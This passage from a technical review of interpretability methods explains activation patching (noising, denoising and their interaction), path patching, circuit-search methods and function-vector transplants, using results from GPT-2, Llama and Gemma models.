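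Joshi and colleagues examined how common such overstatement is by comparing 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims were worded in a way that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. They judged the claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", and attributed the pattern to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

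### Why the two effects differ in a transformer

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, explains where interaction comes from in a transformer and how large it can be. An attention head's output $h$ is added to $r$, the residual stream entering the layer plus the outputs of the layer's other heads. They call $r$ the bypass because it carries information around the head. Everything later in the network is some function $\Psi$ of the sum $r + h$.

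Write $r'$ and $h'$ for the values on the corrupted prompt. The four passes then evaluate the same function at four points:

$$Y(a) = \Psi(r + h), \qquad Y(a', M(a)) = \Psi(r' + h)$$
$$Y(a, M(a')) = \Psi(r + h'), \qquad Y(a') = \Psi(r' + h')$$

Noising changes the head's output while the bypass stays at its clean value, and denoising makes the same change while the bypass stays at its corrupted value. The total effect therefore splits into three parts:

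$$\text{total effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{pure direct effect} + \text{INT}$$

The pure direct effect is $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, the change in the outcome when the bypass switches from corrupted to clean while the head stays corrupted. The interaction appears only when the bypass and the head change together, and the head's measured effect includes all of it under noising but none of it under denoising.

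Let $\delta_M = h - h'$ be the change in the head's output between the prompts, and $\delta_B = r - r'$ the change in the bypass. The four points form a parallelogram with these two changes as its sides. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is an average over the parallelogram of the Hessian of $\Psi$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope of $\Psi$ in one direction changes with movement in another. The size of the interaction is therefore at most $K\,\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|$, where $K$ is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in any direction within the parallelogram. The proof follows from the definitions. One patching effect is the slope of $\Psi$ added up along $\delta_M$ on the clean side of the parallelogram, and the other is the same sum on the corrupted side. They differ by the change in slope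 between the two sides, added up along $\delta_M$. In the product network the mixed second derivative is 1 and both changes are 1, which gives the interaction of +1 in the table.

The interaction is zero if either the head's output or the bypass is the same on both prompts, or if their effects simply add. It must be small if the prompts produce similar activations and the later layers are not sharply curved. When the researchers gradually moved the patched activation of six IOI heads from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound is only an upper limit, so very different prompts can still produce little interaction.

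Some benchmarks test search methods on models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. Tracr stores each variable in separate directions, so effects mostly add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input. A search method can therefore do well on these models without handling the interactions that occur in trained ones.

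### How far the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged each head's noising and denoising effects over many prompt pairs, ranked the heads by each average, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
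|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A word that sets the gender changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17") | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
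| IOI | Three unrelated names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to the distance between the prompts, as the bound suggests. This distance would also explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed one word, had found the two effects nearly equal for attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda had already advised using small changes when exploring, because these raise the usually low sensitivity of denoising and reduce the usually high sensitivity of noising.

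Symmetry may partly explain the two highest correlations. Suppose prompts $p$ and $q$ have opposite answers, and the outcome is the logit difference between those answers. Writing $p$'s activation into the run on $q$ counts as denoising if $p$ is the clean prompt, and as noising if $q$ is. Swapping the roles reverses both the sign of the outcome and the order of subtraction, so the two effects are equal. If each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted, the average noising and denoising effects must agree exactly, however strongly the components interact. This design therefore cancels the average interaction, along with any fixed preference for one name. To detect interaction in such data, a researcher has to measure its absolute size on each pair before averaging.

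The lowest correlations also need caution, because most heads have little effect on any one task, and a rank correlation over all heads gives as much weight to reordering among these heads as to changes near the top. Comparing individual heads shows whether the disagreement matters.

### The IOI heads in both directions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI sentences, each paired with a sentence of the same form containing three unrelated names. The table gives average effects in logits for some heads in the known circuit.

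| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | +0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

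Head 9.9, called L9H9 in the paper, has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads. Its clean output directly raises the logit of "Mary", even in a run on a sentence about other people. Yet corrupting it in the clean run reduces performance by only 0.294 logits, because later heads compensate. One of these is head 10.7, which normally works against the correct name. When all three name movers are disabled, its noising effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27, meaning that it now helps. The contrast is more extreme for head 9.6, a name mover that ranks second by denoising but 142nd by noising, because corrupting it slightly improves performance.

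The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. Restoring their signal about the repeated name in a sentence that mentions neither Mary nor John has almost no effect, probably because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy. This result depends on the prompts. No S-inhibition head had a denoising effect above 0.254 in this experiment, whereas Zhang and Nanda recovered the whole logit difference by restoring these heads together in sentences that contained both names.

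Neither ranking recovers the whole circuit. The published circuit has 26 heads, so a natural test is whether they fill a ranking's top 26. The top 26 under noising includes all nine of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads (previous-token heads give the induction heads information about the preceding word). The top 26 under denoising includes only one of these nine, head 5.5, in 19th place. But head 9.9 ranks 1st under denoising and 12th under noising, and the four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising and between 15th and 128th under noising.

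For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompt pairs exceeded the size of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but they can poorly predict the effect on any particular sentence.

### Patching several components together

Researchers usually test components one at a time and then make claims about a group. This step introduces further interactions. For two components $A$ and $B$, define the cross-interaction as the noising effect of patching both, minus the two separate noising effects:

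$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = \text{noising}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{noising}(A) - \text{noising}(B)$$

The cross-interaction between two components is the change in one component's noising effect when the other is already corrupted. For example, in the greater-than task, replacing the output of the MLP in layer 1 with an average lowers the outcome by 0.374, and doing the same in layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Replacing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This cross-interaction suggests that the two layers partly do the same job, so each matters more when the other is missing.

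Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for any set $C$ of components:

$$\text{noising}(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{noising}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

The second sum contains a term for every group of two or more components in the set. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups. Measuring each head separately, even in both directions, gives none of these terms, so individual scores may not predict the effect of patching the whole set.

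The signs of the two kinds of interaction are easy to confuse. In the max network, $M$ has an INT of −1, but the cross-interaction between $M$ and $B$ is +1, because corrupting both lowers the output by 1 while corrupting either alone doesn't change it. Both signs are reversed in the product network. A positive cross-interaction fits redundancy, and a negative one fits dependence.

In the IOI circuit, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have negative cross-interactions, as expected of heads that work in series. The S-inhibition heads have positive cross-interactions with the negative name movers, because the negative name movers do much of their harm only when the S-inhibition heads are working. For example, corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 reduces the harm done by negative name mover 10.7 from 1.25 logits to 0.62. Yet head 10.7 and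 the duplicate-token heads all have a positive INT in the single-head test, which shows that a head depends on the rest of the network but not which components it depends on or how.

It also fails to show which heads act as backups. Three of the four backups that most resemble name movers have a negative INT, but their effects hardly change when the name movers are corrupted. The same corruption raises the noising effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, although its INT is only −0.07.

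The most striking result concerns the circuit as a whole. Corrupting its 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This was no artefact of averaging, since the larger intervention did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The theorem accounts for the numbers, up to rounding:

$$\underbrace{3.68}_{\text{all heads}} = \underbrace{4.75}_{\text{circuit}} + \underbrace{1.44}_{\text{other heads}} + \underbrace{(-2.52)}_{\text{cross-interaction}}$$

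The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and corrupting them lowers performance by 1.44 logits. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them too recovers 1.08 logits. The measured importance of the circuit therefore includes harm done by heads outside it. Any calculation that treats the effect of corrupting all the heads as the maximum would attribute more than 100% of that effect to this circuit.

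### Using interaction as a diagnostic

One response to these problems is to try to remove the interaction, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues find a drawback in each method they consider. Ranking by denoising excludes the interaction but misses heads that work only in the right context. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but with the symmetric IOI prompts, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names. Treating several heads as one unit brings in the cross-interactions between them.

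They argue instead that researchers should report the interaction as a finding. The closer it is to zero, the less the component's effect depends on which of the two prompts the rest of the network is processing. When it is large, a ranking from either direction may mislead.

This view comes from medical statistics. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) contrasts two kinds of damage through which a cause can lead to disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, but in the paper's simplified example the inflammation heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore matters only while its cause is present, which makes its effect an interaction. High doses of radiation can permanently damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility even after the exposure ends, so that effect needs no interaction.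 A doctor can use this distinction to judge whether removing the cause will still help, but a statistical analysis that discarded the interaction would lose the distinction.

The evidence that interaction is this informative in networks comes mainly from one circuit. Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of the IOI heads by corrupting them in groups, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues could check their own interpretations against those roles. They acknowledge that the IOI heads fall into unusually distinct groups, and that interactions may be hard to interpret where many components share a function. Measuring interaction can narrow the search for important groups, but researchers still need to do that search.

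*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, tries to make that search practical. It scores sets of components together and sometimes holds later components at their original values so that they cannot compensate. In a single test of each group, the backup name movers had a larger noising effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). In the average over many tests with different later components held fixed, the name movers had the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backups).

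Scoring every set is impossible, so they trained a program, JuntaLearner, to find sets with large noising effects. They compared its circuits with those from other methods on 15 combinations of model and task. One measure was the share of the behaviour lost when a small circuit is corrupted, where 1 means as much as is lost by corrupting all the heads. JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 with one setting per model, barely above the 0.64 from noising heads individually and ranking them by signed effect. On Llama-3.1-8B it was faster, taking about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for individual testing. Starting with large sets improved the results on all three models. Holding every eligible later component fixed made the results worse on GPT-2 small and Llama, and on Qwen3-1.7B it produced circuits that were more specific to the task but less complete.

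## Patching a path instead of a component

An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, which feeds into every later layer. The measured effect of replacing that output therefore combines all the routes from the head to the model's answer. These routes can have opposing effects. For example, corrupting name mover 9.6 slightly improves performance on the IOI task because later heads more than compensate for the loss.

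In path patching, the researcher replaces the values passed along chosen paths and leaves the other paths unchanged. A path is a chain of components from input to output, each using the output of the one before it.

### From a sender to a receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out which IOI heads pass information to which. Their version tests the connection from a sender, which is one attention head, to a receiver, which is either the query, key or value of a later head or the final state of the residual stream. It takes four forward passes:

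1. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run a changed prompt, here the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from step 2 written in. Hold every other head at its output from step 1, but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
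4. Run the original prompt once more with the sender back to normal, and write the saved value into the receiver. Let everything after the receiver recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass blocks every route that reaches the receiver through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" connection in this method means only that no other head lies in between. In the fourth pass, only the receiver responds to the changed sender, and the logit difference measures the effect of that response.

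Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They first used the final state of the stream as the receiver. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. Head 9.6 stands out here, but not when its whole output is corrupted, because all later heads were frozen and could not compensate. The researchers then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching into the values of those heads led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching into the keys of the induction heads led them to the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

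Treating keys and values as separate receivers can reveal opposing effects of one head. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the model through the S-inhibition heads' values, but appear to hurt it through those same heads' keys. Patching the whole head would show only the net effect.

The freezing also removes interactions that belong to the mechanism. For example, later name movers depend on what earlier ones have written. So when Wang and colleagues wanted to know what kind of information the S-inhibition heads send, they went back to replacing the heads' whole outputs and letting the rest of the network respond.

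Later studies use the term "path patching" for somewhat different operations. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* leaves the other components unfrozen, so its scores include routes through intermediate components and do not show that two heads communicate directly. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) patches an attention route by replacing the keys and values that the output positions read from one input token, leaving the residual stream at that token unchanged. When the donor prompt differed in only one input, patching this route in a single early layer moved the answer towards the donor's. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, path patching means replacing the value carried by a single connection between two components. A reader comparing these results needs to know which components the researchers froze.

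### One copy of the input for every path

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended the method from one connection to any set of paths. Each hypothesis divides all the paths through a network into important and unimportant ones. To test it, they run the network on a reference input $x_r$ but feed a counterfactual input $x_c$ into every unimportant path. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. Most patching experiments instead change the part that is supposed to matter and look for an effect.

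Paths share components, so the researcher needs some way to change one path without disturbing the others. The solution is to rewrite the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each with a skip connection around it:

$$A(x) = f_0(x) + x, \qquad G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x)$$

Writing this out in full and numbering each occurrence of $x$ gives

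$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The four copies correspond to the four paths: $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ passes through $f_0$ only, $x_2$ through $f_1$ only, and $x_3$ through both. When all four have the same value, the formula gives the original output. Setting $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and the other three to the reference input tests whether $f_0$'s output affects $f_1$.

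Suppose, for example, that $f_0$ doubles its input, $f_1$ squares its input, the reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. The normal output is then $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$, and the output on the counterfactual input is 0.

| Copies set to 0 | Paths changed | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | through $f_0$ only | 10 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | through $f_1$ only | 7 | 5 |
| $x_3$ | through $f_0$, then $f_1$ | 4 | 8 |
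| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | everything through $f_0$ | 2 | 10 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | everything through $f_1$ | 3 | 9 |

Patching $f_0$ as a component changes the output by 10. Path patching attributes 8 of this to the path through $f_1$ and 2 to the skip connection, and these add up exactly because the two paths reach the output separately. Patching $x_2$ alone changes the output by 5 and $x_3$ alone by 8, but patching both changes it by only 9, because $f_1$ squares their sum. Splitting a component into paths therefore does not remove interactions between the paths.

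To score a hypothesis $H$, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues choose a measure of dissimilarity $\delta$, such as the absolute difference between two numbers or the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities. Writing $G_H$ for the network with the counterfactual input in the unimportant paths, they define the average unexplained effect (AUE), the average total effect (ATE) and the proportion explained:

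$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c))\big], \qquad \text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(G(x_r),\, G(x_c))\big]$$

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{AUE}(H)}{\text{ATE}}$$

In the example, the hypothesis that only the path through both layers is unimportant leaves 8 of 12 unexplained, so it explains 33%. The score can fall below 0%, and it has the usual faults of a ratio. Because $\delta$ applies to each pair of inputs before the averaging, an error that raises the output on one prompt cannot cancel one that lowers it on another. The average can still be low when a few inputs have large errors.

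Like denoising, the score measures sufficiency, so a high value does not mean the list of paths is complete. For example, if several identical parts of a network determine the output by majority vote, any set containing a majority of them has an average unexplained effect of zero, even if it omits the others.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the same counterfactual input to all the unimportant paths in a run. If three components compute the same function and a later one averages their outputs, a shared counterfactual input produces an average that could occur in normal use, while three different inputs produce one that might never occur. Sharing one input also lets paths that cancel each other count as unimportant together, even if changing either alone would alter the output.

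Which components count as unimportant depends on the set of counterfactual inputs. In GPT-2 small, the researchers studied completions of "The organization estimates that [N]-" for different numbers N. The model continued with a number 88.1% of the time. Giving head 5.6 an activation from a prompt with another number barely changed this (88.0%), but giving the head an input corrupted with noise lowered it to 82.5%. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that the preceding token is a number, which is true of every prompt in the set. Path patching was therefore correct to exclude the head from an explanation of how the *value* of N affects the answer. Treating all but 8 of the 144 heads as unimportant still explained 98.0% of the behaviour, with the MLP layers left intact.

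### Testing the standard account of induction

Their main experiment tested a well-known explanation of induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence as it went before. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns high probability to "athan". According to this explanation, the prediction depends on two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer marks the first "athan" as the token that follows "N". At the second "N", an induction head attends to the token with that mark and copies it to the output.

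The researchers used a small transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Positional information enters only the heads' queries and keys, not the residual stream. They identified head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads from their attention patterns. They tested the model on the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out documents and measured the loss on each token, which depends only on the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

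The baseline was to treat every path through the two induction heads as unimportant, which changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. On the resulting scale, 0% is as bad as this baseline, and 100% means that the loss is unchanged on every token.

In the standard account of induction heads, the value depends only on the token being copied and the query only on the current token, both arriving directly through the skip connection. The key depends only on the previous-token head. The researchers tested these three claims one at a time, then all together, and added paths wherever the result fell short.

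| Paths counted as important | Value | Query | Key | Query and key | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | – | 28.2% |
| Plus first-layer heads that read the token at the relevant position | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Plus a window of three recent tokens for queries and keys | – | – | – | 59.5% | 55.2% |
| Plus direct routes into the key of head 1.5 | – | – | – | – | 73.5% |

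The first refinement accounted for several first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. Their output there is a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads may have learned to read alongside the original. This refinement helped the value and the query a great deal but hardly helped the key. Other heads, especially 0.6, attend to several recent tokens, which suggested that the model matches sequences longer than one token. Allowing for this raised the combined score to 55.2%.

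To find what was still missing from their explanation, the researchers took individual passages and coloured each token by whether patching raised or lowered its loss. The patched model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had appeared before, even where no sequence was repeating. They concluded that head 1.5 also follows a cruder rule, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the proportion explained to 73.5%.

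A comparison of two subsets supports this diagnosis. Before the parroting paths were added, the hypothesis explained 76% of the total effect on tokens where induction helps (0.219 of 0.907 was unexplained) and 46% on uncommon words that had already appeared (0.777 of 1.444 was unexplained). The paper's figures for the full data are less consistent. An unexplained effect of 0.244 out of a total of 0.432 would mean 44% was explained, not the reported 55.2%, and the total does not match the earlier baseline of 0.702.

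In the first row of the table, the three parts of the explanation score roughly 50% to 65% when tested separately, but 28% when tested together. Each separate test disturbs one input of the induction heads and leaves the other two intact. The combined test disturbs all three, so the heads compare a wrong query with a wrong key, and the misdirected attention then copies a wrong value. A researcher who ran only the separate tests would have greatly overestimated how much the full mechanism explains.

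### The recanting witness

Path patching can make one component send two different values at once. In the numerical example, setting only $x_3$ to 0 makes $f_0$ send 0 to $f_1$ but 2 to the output. The layer $f_1$ then receives 1, although it receives 3 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual input.

In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) analysed this situation using a medical example. AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches do not. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with antibiotics given as if the patient had not taken AZT. Survival must then depend on the pneumonia that occurs with AZT, while the antibiotic treatment depends on the pneumonia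 that would have occurred without it.

Here, pneumonia is a recanting witness, a variable that would have to take one value along one path and a different value along another. A variable is a recanting witness if an open path leads to it from the cause, and both an open and a blocked path lead from it to the outcome. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine the effect along the open paths when such a variable exists. If none exists, and no hidden factor influences several of the variables, experiments can determine the effect. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

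The proof compares two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of person. In both, a condition occurs in two thirds of people without a treatment and in one third with it. In the first population, the treatment causes the condition in one type and removes it from the other two. In the second, it removes the condition from one type and has no effect on the others. No experiment can tell these populations apart, because nobody can be observed both with and without the treatment, but the effect along a single path can differ between them.

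Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that, in a transformer, the bypass around each component means every patch has a recanting witness. To measure what passes through one head, the researcher has to give the head one version of the residual stream and the bypass another.

An experimenter can still compute the path's effect in a network, because both versions of any activation can be saved. Rewriting the network as a tree gives the witness a separate copy for each version. The effect still depends on what the other paths carry. In the numerical example, switching the path through both layers from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 8 if the other paths carry 1, but switching it from 0 to 1 raises the output by only 4 if they carry 0. The same gap between noising and denoising appears when patching whole components. Linear models are an exception to the theorem of Avin and colleagues, and the gap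 also disappears in them.

### Searching among too many paths

The two-layer example has four paths, and each further layer of the same kind doubles the number. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of the 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. Over 12 layers, that gives $26^{12}$ paths, or about $10^{17}$, even without distinguishing token positions or queries, keys and values.

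Testing a given hypothesis takes a manageable amount of compute, because the paths share most of their calculations and a program can store the repeated parts. Finding a good hypothesis is much harder. Even counting only single connections between heads, GPT-2 small has 28,512 combinations of a sender and a later head's query, key or value. Testing them all with the method of Wang and colleagues would take about 57,000 passes per pair of prompts. They avoided this by searching only for heads that send to receivers they had already found. ACDC, an automatic search, also works backward. It patches each connection in turn, discards those with an effect below a chosen threshold, and then examines the connections that feed the ones it kept. The compute required still limits which models researchers study. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) ran path patching on Gemma-2-2B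 because patching Llama-3.1-70B required too much compute.

*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Its method, Isolating Path Effects, removes the first component's output or replaces it with that component's output on a counterfactual input. It adds the resulting change to the next component's normal input, recalculates only that component, and passes on only the change in its output. In the numerical example, the output of $f_0$ changes by −2, so the input of $f_1$ falls from 3 to 1 and its output falls from 9 to 1. The change that reaches the final output is −8, as in the tree.

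The search builds paths backwards from the output and extends only those whose effect exceeds a threshold. It assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. This assumption can fail when two routes into a component nearly cancel, because the shorter path then looks unimportant even though each longer one matters. On the IOI task, the method recovered 97.5% of the known circuit's nodes but only 47.6% of its connections. Both figures measure only how much of the known circuit the search found, so a search that also returned many irrelevant heads could still score well.

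Results on the MIB benchmark were uneven. On one of its measures of how well discovered circuits perform, where higher is better, the version with counterfactual inputs scored 2.24 for IOI in GPT-2 small, close to the 2.30 of patching connections individually. The version that removed paths scored 0.72. On the same task in Qwen-2.5, the counterfactual version scored 0.35, barely above the 0.28 of a random circuit and far below the 1.21 of patching individual connections. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too little of the larger model. The benchmark also required them to convert path scores into connection scores, so it did not test the paths themselves.

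A different approach tries to make the paths independent. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, divide each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 terms that add up exactly to its output. An MLP does not respond additively to its inputs, so they write

$$\text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x) + x) = \text{mlp}(\text{attn}(x)) + \text{mlp}(x) + \text{compensation}$$

The compensation term is whatever makes the two sides equal. The next step is to apply ACDC to small batches of text, and then to altered versions that keep only the last token or only the background context. A path belongs to a skill if it often appears in the circuit for the original text but not in the circuit for either altered version.

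Deleting the 325 to 622 paths assigned to a skill reduced agreement with the model's original output to between 0% and 8%, while deleting 500 random paths reduced it to between 18% and 30%. The paths clearly matter, but the experiment does not tie them to particular skills. For example, deleting the paths for in-context learning reduced agreement to 1% or less on text that required only the simpler previous-token skill. The exact decomposition is also only a partial solution, because it puts the interactions between paths into compensation terms, which the method does not assign to any skill.

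Testing fewer heads also saves computation. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) first uses pruning, a family of methods for shrinking networks, to discard heads that are unlikely to matter. Ordinary pruning scores a head by its weights and activations, and tends to discard heads that become active only on a particular task. *APP* therefore adds a second score based on how much the activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. It then runs path patching on every head retained under either score.

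In four models of up to 7 billion parameters, this reduced the number of heads to search by 56% on average and the computation by roughly 60% to 93%. Averaged over five tasks, the resulting circuits restored 70% of the original logit difference, compared with 76% for circuits from full path patching. The circuits differed more in which heads they contained, with the faster method recovering on average 52% to 78% of the heads found by the full search, depending on the task. Andersen and colleagues describe this as substantial overlap, but a user checking whether a particular head belongs to the mechanism would often get a different answer from the faster method. The method also leaves out MLP layers, so it is a poor choice for behaviours that depend heavily on them, such as factual recall.

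## Transplanting a state into another prompt or another model

The patches described so far mostly test whether an activation matters for one behaviour in one kind of prompt. But many claims about components are broader. Saying that a head "selects addition" or that a vector "represents the task" implies that the same state would produce the same behaviour elsewhere. Transplantation tests this by copying the state into a prompt that calls for a different behaviour, or into another model, and checking whether the original behaviour appears there.

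### How a transplant differs from a repair

Suppose that deleting a head's output damages a model's answer to "What time is it 3 hours after 5:00?", and that putting the original output back repairs it. The repair shows that the model needs this output on this prompt, but not what the output carries. It could be the instruction to add, the fact that the question is about time, or a constant that later layers rely on. A transplant can help to separate these possibilities:

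1. Choose a donor prompt and a recipient prompt that match in wording and answer format but call for different behaviours, such as "3 hours after 5:00" and "3 hours before 5:00".
2. Run the donor prompt and save the state at the chosen site.
3. Run the recipient prompt with that state written in, and let everything later recompute.
4. Record which answer the model now ranks first. If the state carries the instruction to add, the answer should change from 2:00 to 8:00.

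The test requires the model's answer to change. A patch that triples the probability of 8:00, from 1% to 3%, would not change what the model writes. Anything in the donor's state that makes times more likely in general could cause such a rise.

When the donor and recipient prompts contain the same numbers and the recipient's answer changes to 8:00, the transplanted state could be carrying either addition or the donor's answer. Using "2 hours after 9:00" as the donor separates these explanations. The recipient should still answer 8:00 if the state carries addition, but 11:00 if it carries the donor's answer.

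### Function vectors

The best-known successful transplants come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, after several pairs of antonyms, the model answers a new word with its antonym.

To find the heads that carry the task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for task $t$. They then shuffled the example answers, so that the prompts no longer demonstrated a task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. Heads scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer across many tasks. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of the highest-scoring heads:

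$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

The set contained 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers, without removing what was already there. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

| Recipient prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
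|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The choice of heads mattered, since adding the average of the whole residual stream to GPT-J achieved only 9.5% without examples.

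The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a function vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers instead of writing the answer directly.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) refines the method by selecting heads from one forward pass per prompt, without contrasting prompts. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced the main findings about where transferable task states form, but could not use function vectors to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

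### Transplanting the whole residual stream

A function vector is a small state that researchers assemble from selected heads, whereas Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) copied the entire residual stream in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma 2-2B-it always wrapped its output in code fences (the marks that set off a block of code), and an explicit instruction against fences always removed them. Copying the stream at layers 20 to 25 from a run with that instruction into a run without it removed the fences in 10 out of 10 cases across this model and Gemma 3-1B.

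This result is easier to get than it looks. Gemma 2-2B has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25, so the patch includes the last one. Wherever the patch is applied, the model's next-token prediction is therefore the donor's. The interesting claim is that format is separable from content, so the recipient takes on the donor's format but keeps its own answer. The reported score counts only whether the fences disappeared. Using donors whose sums differ from the recipients' would test the claim directly.

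Galeone and colleagues obtained a different result for questions about invented places, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated invented from real names perfectly, yet the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Adding the direction between the average activations for the two kinds of name was intended to make the model refuse more often, but it refused less often. A second direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words, reduced made-up answers to about 40%. Each intervention added a single direction instead of copying the whole stream, so the contrast with the formatting result reflects a difference in method as well as in behaviour.

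### Four kinds of evidence that come apart

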